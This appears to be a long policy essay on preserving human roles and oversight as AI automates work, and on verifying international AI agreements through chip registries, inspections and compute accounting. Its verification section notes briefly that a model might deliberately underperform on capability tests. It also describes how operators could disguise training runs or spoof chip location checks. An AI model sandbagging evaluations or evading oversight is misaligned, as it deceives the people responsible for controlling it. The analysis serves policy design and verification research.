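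The ILO extended some of these protections beyond Europe on 12 June 2026, when it adopted the first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The United States voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, is weaker than the EU directive because it lets an algorithm dismiss a worker before a human reviews the decision. Platforms must tell workers in advance that they use automated systems. Workers can request a written explanation of any automated decision that seriously harms their access to work. They can also request a review if the decision withholds their pay, suspends them or dismisses them. The platform must ensure "appropriate human involvement", which the convention does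 not define. The ILO planned a second document with detailed guidance but ran out of time to finish it.

Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, criticises the convention for not requiring a substantive human review. It also points out that these rights apply only to decisions "generated" by automated systems, which leaves it unclear whether they cover decisions made partly by humans. A platform might then escape the duty to explain a dismissal by adding a manager who approves whatever the algorithm recommends. The EU directive has less of this problem, since it reserves the decision itself for a human.

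Convention 193 will come into force twelve months after two countries ratify it, so not before June 2027. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, and they may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where substantial special problems arise. The employment law firm Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers* reports that negotiators argued hard over the rules on automated management, partly because some thought the ILO should not set standards for technology.

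The convention also covers only platforms. A warehouse worker whose employer uses the same kind of algorithm has no right to a review under it, although Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that nothing shows the risks are confined to platform work. Santoro and Stone warn on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that uneven national rules let firms send AI-intensive work wherever protection is weakest. Each country applies the convention to platforms and workers in its own territory, so a platform could easily move online tasks such as labelling data by hiring people in countries that have not ratified it.

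### Two pilots, two train crew

Minimum staffing rules predate modern AI, and the strictest are in aviation. US rules for scheduled airlines require at least two pilots, and EU rules require two on passenger jets. Airliners once needed a larger crew, including a flight engineer who managed the engines and other systems until automation took over most of that work. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely with a crew of two, and the engineer's position gradually disappeared.

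More recently, manufacturers and airlines were interested in letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flew alone, which could cut the crew on some long flights from three or four to two. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research that found nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody would be there to catch their mistakes. The agency turned instead to better automation to support two pilots. The second pilot probably stayed because airlines had the burden of proving that one pilot was as safe, and nobody had to prove that the second was indispensable.

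The US rule on trains has been much less stable. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum of two crew members in 2016, dropped the proposal in 2019, and adopted a rule in 2024 that requires two on most trains. Railways challenged it in court. The rule lets some existing one-person operations continue and lets railways apply for new ones if they submit a risk assessment.

Even without an exemption, railways can use fewer crews by running longer trains. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that average train length at two large railways had grown by about a quarter since 2008. If each train carries a quarter more freight, the same freight needs a fifth fewer trains and a fifth fewer crew members, even with two people still on every train.

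### Safety drivers and dockworkers

Legal requirements for safety drivers, who sit in a self-driving car and take over if it makes a mistake, have weakened fastest. California used to require safety drivers for all testing but now permits self-driving taxis without them. Its legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In these cases the safety driver was required for an early stage of testing, so companies could expect the position to end.

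Guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in December 2023 let fully driverless taxis operate in designated areas with remote safety staff, provided that each person supervises no more than three vehicles. A company with 300 taxis on the road needs at least 100 people watching them. That is a third as many positions as putting a driver in every car would require, but unlike Article 14, the guidelines limit how much each person can be assigned to oversee. A company could still ask the government to raise the limit as its cars improve, and each change would be easy to make. If the limit rose to 30 cars per person, the same fleet would need 10 people.

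The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents port workers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, largely over pay and automation. The contract that followed runs until September 2030 and continues to prohibit fully automated equipment, meaning equipment that works without any human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes if they agree with the union on staffing, and reportedly have to hire additional workers when they do.

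The definition still allows employers to use semi-automated cranes. Such a crane can stack containers by itself and need a remote operator only to lower one onto a truck, so one person can serve several cranes. This is why the union wanted staffing numbers as well as a ban. On the West Coast, another union accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for money and guarantees, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their work.

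The East Coast ban has held because the union can close the ports and shippers cannot easily send New York's imports elsewhere, but the union must win the ban again every few years, when its contract expires. The two-pilot rule is also hard to avoid, because an airline must meet the rules of every country it flies to. The claims officers would lack this kind of protection because their work can quickly be moved to another country.

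### What governments have promised one another

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest role that the two leading AI powers have jointly reserved for people. The affirmation is one sentence in each government's account of the meeting, and neither sentence defines human control or provides for inspections.

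The US-China statement also covers only the final decision. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, judge how reliable the warning is and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised more broadly to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. That wording would preserve more positions, including those of the officers who assess warnings. The US-China statement was probably easy to agree on because no leader wants to hand over the power to start a nuclear war, and neither country gave up anything it was planning to do.

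Restricting autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, would require countries to give something up. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, more than 70 countries said they were ready to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Negotiators had already agreed on draft elements by consensus. Nigeria's defence minister argued that any rules also had to assure countries that restraint would not endanger their security.

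The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate, since any of the 128 member states can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

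The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 countries that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

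Those countries could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of a new one too, which would leave many of the most advanced weapons uncovered.

Even a binding treaty could preserve very few positions, depending on how it defined control. An army with 1,000 drones in the air might need hundreds of operators if a person had to approve each target, but only one if a commander could approve an area and a time in which the drones choose their own targets. Supporters of a treaty often ask for "meaningful human control", which could describe either arrangement. The number of operators would therefore depend on detailed rules that the experts have yet to write.

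The September 2026 call for human control of AI in general is broader and weaker still. Twenty countries and the EU asked for increasingly capable AI to remain under meaningful human oversight, and for talks on an international institution that could set common standards. *World leaders want AI to remain under human control* (El Khyat, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among them. The call creates no enforceable rules and reserves no particular position, so firms don't need to do anything to comply. It does give governments an agreed starting point for a treaty that would do both.

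### When the machine is safer

Reserving a position for a person can do harm if a machine does the job better. The best evidence comes from driving, because the car company Waymo has published comparisons between its driverless taxis and human drivers. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. According to that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. A law that reserved driving itself for people would give up that improvement in safety.

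Waymo produced this figure itself, though outsiders can check part of it because US companies must report crashes of self-driving cars to the federal government. The comparison is with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk or exhausted, and a sober professional would presumably do better. Waymo also chose where to operate, so the results may not hold in snow or on country roads. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence, since at the average US rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three in that distance.

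More importantly for staffing rules, the analysis compares Waymo's cars with people driving alone, not with the same cars carrying a safety driver or under closer remote supervision. A safety driver would leave the software in control most of the time, so most of its advantage would remain. The driver might prevent some of the remaining crashes, or cause others by taking over at the wrong moment. It is more certain that the driver's wage would make rides more expensive. Some passengers would then drive themselves, with the higher risk that Waymo's comparison implies.

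Remote supervision costs less because one person can watch several cars. Waymo already has remote staff who give its cars guidance when needed, so the 82% figure is for cars with some human help. Injury statistics also leave out some failures. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. A remote supervisor with the authority to stop the cars would be most useful in situations like that, which are rare and easy for a person to recognise.

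On this evidence, requiring a human driver in the cities where Waymo operates would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. Requiring a safety driver is harder to judge, but it looks expensive for a benefit nobody has measured. The case for requiring remote supervisors is stronger, at least until the cars can handle closed roads as reliably as ordinary ones.

The claims office has no equivalent of the injury-crash comparison, because police and insurers record most serious crashes, but a wrongful refusal doesn't appear in the statistics if the policyholder accepts it. A regulator could have officers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's draft, then compare the results. Without such a test, it would struggle to know whether the officers whose positions it protects make the decisions better or worse.

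## Whether people in those positions still oversee

A law can keep four claims officers in their jobs without ensuring that they catch the AI system's mistakes. Their contribution depends on their catch rate, meaning the share of wrong drafts that they notice and correct. If p is the share of drafts that are wrong and q is the catch rate, the share of decisions that go out wrong is

p(1 − q)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on paying people to check an AI assistant's work, starts from the same relationship. Suppose 2% of the drafts for the insurer's 60,000 yearly claims are wrong, or 1,200 drafts. Officers who catch 80% of the errors let 240 through, while officers who catch 10% let 1,080 through. An inspector who only counted positions would not see this difference.

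A better AI system lowers p, but it also tends to lower q. If only 0.3% of drafts are wrong and nobody checks any of them, 180 wrong decisions go out, fewer than the alert officers let through with the older system. Weaker oversight therefore doesn't always mean more day-to-day mistakes. The greater danger is that a new kind of failure makes the error rate jump after people have stopped checking. For example, an update could make the system refuse every claim from one town.

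### Trusting a system that is usually right

Researchers first studied automation bias in cockpits. In the late 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator whose automation failed to report some problems. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, error rates in such studies were around 55% even when pilots had access to the information needed to catch the mistake.

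In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events, so the aid seems to have caused most of the misses.

Doctors show the same tendency. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better but still got only about 46% right when the suggestion was wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a study of how to preserve human skill, cites the figures for inexperienced readers.

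Warning people about AI errors is not enough to ensure that they catch them. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Courts in several countries have also caught lawyers filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI, even though those lawyers could be fined for not checking. Nobody knows how many other lawyers checked properly.

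People can also trust AI too little. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes research in which radiologists given high-quality AI predictions did not become more accurate, because they weighted the predictions wrongly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such misjudgements affect effort, and finds that they determine whether better AI improves joint results. An officer who overrates the system stops checking it, while one who underrates it may spend hours redoing correct work.

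Some experiments support keeping the person. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on breast imaging, reports one in which readers found 86% of cancers with AI support, compared with 83% without it, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy women, compared with 77%. They took about as long with AI (149 seconds) as without it (146 seconds).

### Losing the skill to disagree

To reject a bad draft, an officer has to know what a good decision looks like. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested whether routine use of AI weakens this kind of knowledge by comparing colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 procedures.

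That is a drop of about a fifth within months. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse among beginners. Those who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, though the study covered only six people. The software may show beginners what to look for but let experts stop looking for themselves. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial from Norway, describes the evidence for either effect as scarce.

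*The Institutional Window* calculates how much practice would prevent a decline. In its model, people learn when they work through a case that the AI gets wrong, and lose skill on cases they leave to it. The minimum share of cases they must do without relying on the machine is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from working through a failure, and γ is the skill lost on each case left to the AI. The table uses made-up values in which one failure teaches ten times as much as one neglected case erodes. Its last column supposes that a case the AI gets right also teaches something, a fifth as much as a failure.

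| AI failure rate | Minimum share, if only failures teach | Minimum share, if correct cases also teach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 33% |

The middle column resembles the paper's result for radiology, where doctors would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine, which would remove most of the reason for buying it. In the last column, the required share still rises as AI improves, as the paper proves it must whenever people learn less from correct outputs than from failures, but it levels off at a third. How much practice a rule should require therefore depends on how much people learn from ordinary cases, which the colonoscopy studies did not measure.

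### More output than anyone can read

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months after a computer program flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Cigna disputed how the report portrayed its process.

Programmers also have more AI work to review. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. For every 100 lines that people wrote, AI wrote about 33 in October 2024 and 300 in 2026. If developers kept writing as much code themselves, they would have nine times as much AI code to review as in 2024.

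*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory around this shortage of attention. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but limited human time keeps the cost of having a person verify the result from falling as fast. As this gap widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check. Firms still gain by using that work, because they keep the savings while much of the harm from hidden errors falls on others.

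The claims office shows why the pressure is strong. If checking a draft properly takes half an hour, as long as deciding the claim by hand, automating saves officers time only if they check fewer drafts or check them badly. A rule requiring a full check of every draft would cancel most of the saving.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, partly because firms stop hiring juniors. Meanwhile, the remaining experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. In the claims office, each correction an officer makes could help train the next version.

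This is a theory without data, and it depends on verification continuing to take a lot of work. Software can do some checks instantly, such as confirming that a plumber's invoice adds up, which leaves the officer to judge whether the pipe really burst. Catalini and colleagues warn against going further and letting AI verify AI, because both systems may miss the same errors. If two systems each miss 10% of wrong drafts independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same drafts, the second system adds nothing. An insurer would have to measure how much their misses overlap before relying on the second system.

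### Paying people to stay alert

Employers can also discourage disagreement directly. In 2023 the medical news outlet STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide, but staff who often disagreed with it would have missed the target even if they had good reasons.

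Even an employer that wants careful checking may struggle to pay for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argued in 2025 that motivating people to oversee AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, because careful checking takes as much effort as before but makes a difference less often. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises this result.

Suppose checking costs an officer half an hour of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the insurer pays a bonus for every claim that turns out to be right. The officer could approve everything unread and still collect most of the bonuses. Checking is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least 0.5/(0.8p) hours' pay:

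| Share of drafts that are wrong | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 6 hours' pay per correct claim |
| 1% | About 63 hours' pay |
| 0.1% | 625 hours' pay |

No insurer would pay 63 hours' wages for half an hour of attention. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as AI improves.

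Many people are more conscientious than this. A claims officer may check carefully because they would hate to refuse an honest policyholder. The result also depends on the employer seeing only final accuracy, and the paper then designs better payments. The insurer could, for example, plant errors in 2% of the drafts and reward officers for catching them. A reward of about 31 hours' pay per catch would make checking worthwhile however rare real errors became. Officers would earn it on only 1.6% of drafts, so it would cost the insurer an average of about half an hour's pay per draft, which is what the effort is worth.

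### The second reader in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested example of AI taking over a checking role. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The work is also monotonous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes readers going through hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

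A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment.

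| | Two radiologists | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100 | 56 |

These figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and, for the share of cancers found, from the trial's final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026. False alarms did not rise significantly with AI, and in an interim analysis of 80,033 women the rate was 1.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

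The workload fell by 44%, from two readings per examination to about 1.12, so roughly one examination in eight still had a second reader, mainly those where the AI suspected cancer. For the rest, a single radiologist had to notice anything the AI had missed, while seeing the lower score it had given.

That situation is probably not rare. In Norwegian data, the software version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening. If Swedish cancers were similar, about one in eight would have gone to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a software update can change how many cancers two people look at, even if the clinic's rules stay the same.

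The trial's results already reflect any automation bias among the readers, but were still better than those of two radiologists. If a law had required two human readers for every woman, it would have protected more positions, but radiologists would have found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women. However, the readers in the trial had learned their skill before AI took over much of the work, so the trial cannot show how well radiologists who have always worked with the AI's score would catch its mistakes.

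Another arrangement keeps the human readers independent. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It prevents automation bias in the first two readings, but radiologists still have to do both, so health services short of radiologists may prefer the other arrangement.

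### Who checks the work that builds AI

AI companies' own research is a harder case because mistakes may not show up for months, whereas a later scan or biopsy can confirm a cancer. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But only 11.9% of proposed changes needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on that model, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research overall and that humans remained involved.

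The 88.1% figure is reassuring about how much people still do, but it doesn't measure how often they catch problems. It includes a researcher who types "keep going" three times but not one who gives a single instruction and then carefully reviews the result. It could also fall for a good reason, such as clearer instructions. By late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

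At OpenAI, AI agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time and not productivity. But running time still limits how closely people can supervise. A researcher who spent the whole day reading the agents' work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it.

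OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A treaty could reserve those decisions for people without slowing automation, since OpenAI already works that way. Whether the decisions amount to oversight depends on whether the people making them can still judge the underlying research. For now, people still have much of that research to do themselves. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

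Outsiders know less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Experts also disagree about how worried to be. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who expect automated research to weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

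### What a rule would have to protect

A rule would have to protect enough time for each case as well as the job itself. The evidence for this is indirect. The Cigna doctors had almost no time per case, and the readers in the experiment that *ESR Essentials* describes became more accurate with AI while taking as long as before. Neither case shows how many minutes a burst-pipe claim needs. A regulator could find out by testing officers at different speeds, then cap the daily number of files at the point where the share of errors they catch starts to fall.

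Officers also need practice working without AI, which the World Economic Forum compares to pilots regularly flying by hand. The Polish colonoscopy study supports the need for practice, though it is one observational study, and nobody has shown how much practice is enough. If officers decided a tenth of the 12,000 refusals without seeing the AI's draft, at half an hour each, that would take 600 hours a year. This would add almost no time for an insurer whose officers already spend half an hour on each draft, but for one that allows them a minute, it would take three times as long as all its checking does now.

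The authority to stop the system has the least measured evidence behind it, and sometimes people shouldn't use it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes US Navy pilots who keep their hands off the controls while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely. A rule should therefore specify what an overseer may stop and when. In the claims office, the most useful power is probably to suspend the system and send its claims to people without a manager's permission. The office would have to drop targets like the one STAT reported, since they punish staff for using their authority. The World Economic Forum wants overseers to show that they can override a system, and a regulator could test this with an unannounced drill.

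The evidence for planting errors is stronger. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Rarity alone can make people miss targets, even when they aren't relying on a machine. Airports have long used software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure how many they catch.

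An officer who spends half an hour on each draft handles 3,000 a year. With planted errors in 60 of them, or 2%, the insurer could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 10 percentage points. Somebody would have to remove the planted errors before any policyholder received a wrong decision. The insurer should not choose the errors itself, because it could make them easy to spot. Nobody can plant a kind of error they have not thought of, but the claims that officers decide without seeing a draft would help reveal such errors. For example, if an update made the system refuse every claim from one town, the officers' own decisions would soon differ from the system's.

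## How compliance could be checked across borders

An insurance regulator can test claims officers in its own country but not abroad. Governments that agreed to slow automation would therefore need ways to check on one another. Each would want to know how many AI chips the others have, what those chips are used for, how capable the models are, and whether people do the work that the agreement reserves for them.

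Most of the research so far is about chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that a country's declarations are true from checking that it has left nothing out. Inspectors need to do both, because a country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever check was easier to get past. Strict inspections of declared data centres therefore achieve little if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

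### Finding the chips

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch. Scher and Thiergart (2024) report in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, and owners would then record every sale or move in a shared registry. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry within a year.

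Sales records miss smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments.

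Chips sold before any registry existed leave a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think investigators could trace much of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The table shows why size matters. Its last column assumes, as before, that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

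| H100 chips | Power | What an observer sees | Time to reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | An industrial site that is difficult to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A small building with unusually large cooling towers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

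A country could therefore complete a forbidden training run in four months with one container parked behind a warehouse. These descriptions also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government trying to hide its chips could conceal clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, which is unusual for a business, but a steady 10 megawatts could also belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the container.

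Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than search for buildings. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry, and install cameras to guard against chips being removed between visits. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai could not reply that quickly to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away. But if someone extracted the chip's key, a device in Singapore could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough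 against a determined government, and they expect a secure version to take two to four years.

The US Congress is considering a simpler version for exported chips, the Chip Security Act. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic" audits instead of tracking. An owner who knew the date of an audit could bring smuggled chips back for that day.

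A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Telling training from everyday use

A data centre training a model looks much like one running a finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, that training might use 40% of a chip's capacity and running a model 20%. A government could disguise training by slowing it until it used only 20%. That would double the time or the number of chips required, but the government might accept that for a secret project.

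The best method available now is to limit the network connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a finished model can run on a few dozen. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside, enough for text but not for training updates. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limits might block permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training across slow connections could make them ineffective.

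This method suits a ban on very large training runs but not the draft treaty's lower limit, because a single group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months without exchanging data with any other group.

Inspectors could instead account for how the chips spend their time. The operator would record everything its chips did, and inspectors would repeat random pieces of that work to confirm the record. They would then check that too little time was left over for a forbidden run. If a data centre has C chips that each perform r operations a second for T seconds, the largest share of its work that can remain unexplained is

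F / (C·r·T)

where F is the limit on a training run. For 10,000 chips over a year, a limit of 10²⁶ would allow about 32% to remain unexplained, but a limit of 10²⁴ would allow only 0.3%. Honest records are not that precise. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference would be enough for five forbidden runs.

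Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their models, and none exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which would not require processors that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but it would not help them find undeclared chips.

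The table gives Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates of how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, inspections and cameras | Under 1 year | Undeclared chips |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | Someone has to talk |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Better training methods |
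| Matching power use to a pattern recorded while inspectors could see the code | Under 2 years | Each new kind of work needs a new pattern |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Stolen keys |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1 to 4 years | Weak chip security |
| Repeating samples of declared work | 1 to 5 years | No trusted data centre |
| A secure processor sealed in with each chip | 2 to 5 years | Hidden flaws added by a manufacturer |

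These estimates date from November 2024, but governments should probably not subtract the two years since then, because in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described technical solutions for monitoring chips as proposed but unfinished. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on exports alone that the United States could introduce in about a year.

### Testing models and watching researchers

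To enforce a ceiling on a model's abilities, inspectors must test the right model, keep it secret, and get its best performance. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, can show that the model inspectors tested is the one customers use. Getting its best performance is harder, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests, and a capable model might do so without being told to. The developer might also have a stronger model that it never declares. Intelligence agencies could notice a powerful model being used in the economy, but Scher and Thiergart think agencies might miss one that a country used only for AI research or cyberattacks.

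Research itself needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the improvements in method behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

A ban on research would therefore depend more on monitoring people than on monitoring chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Informers could also receive rewards. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The resident evaluators in Amodei's plan could also watch for banned research, much as US government inspectors have worked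 full-time at nuclear power plants since 1978. These methods become less useful as AI takes over the research, because copied models are harder to find than researchers, who can also defect to another country.

### Checking the claims office

None of the chip methods would reveal that an insurer had stopped using claims officers. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sport to look almost the same to outside sensors as one answering questions about cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for months, but the insurer could run its model on a single chip. Checking a limit on deployment therefore requires evidence from the businesses that use AI, including their bills, payroll, licences and decision logs.

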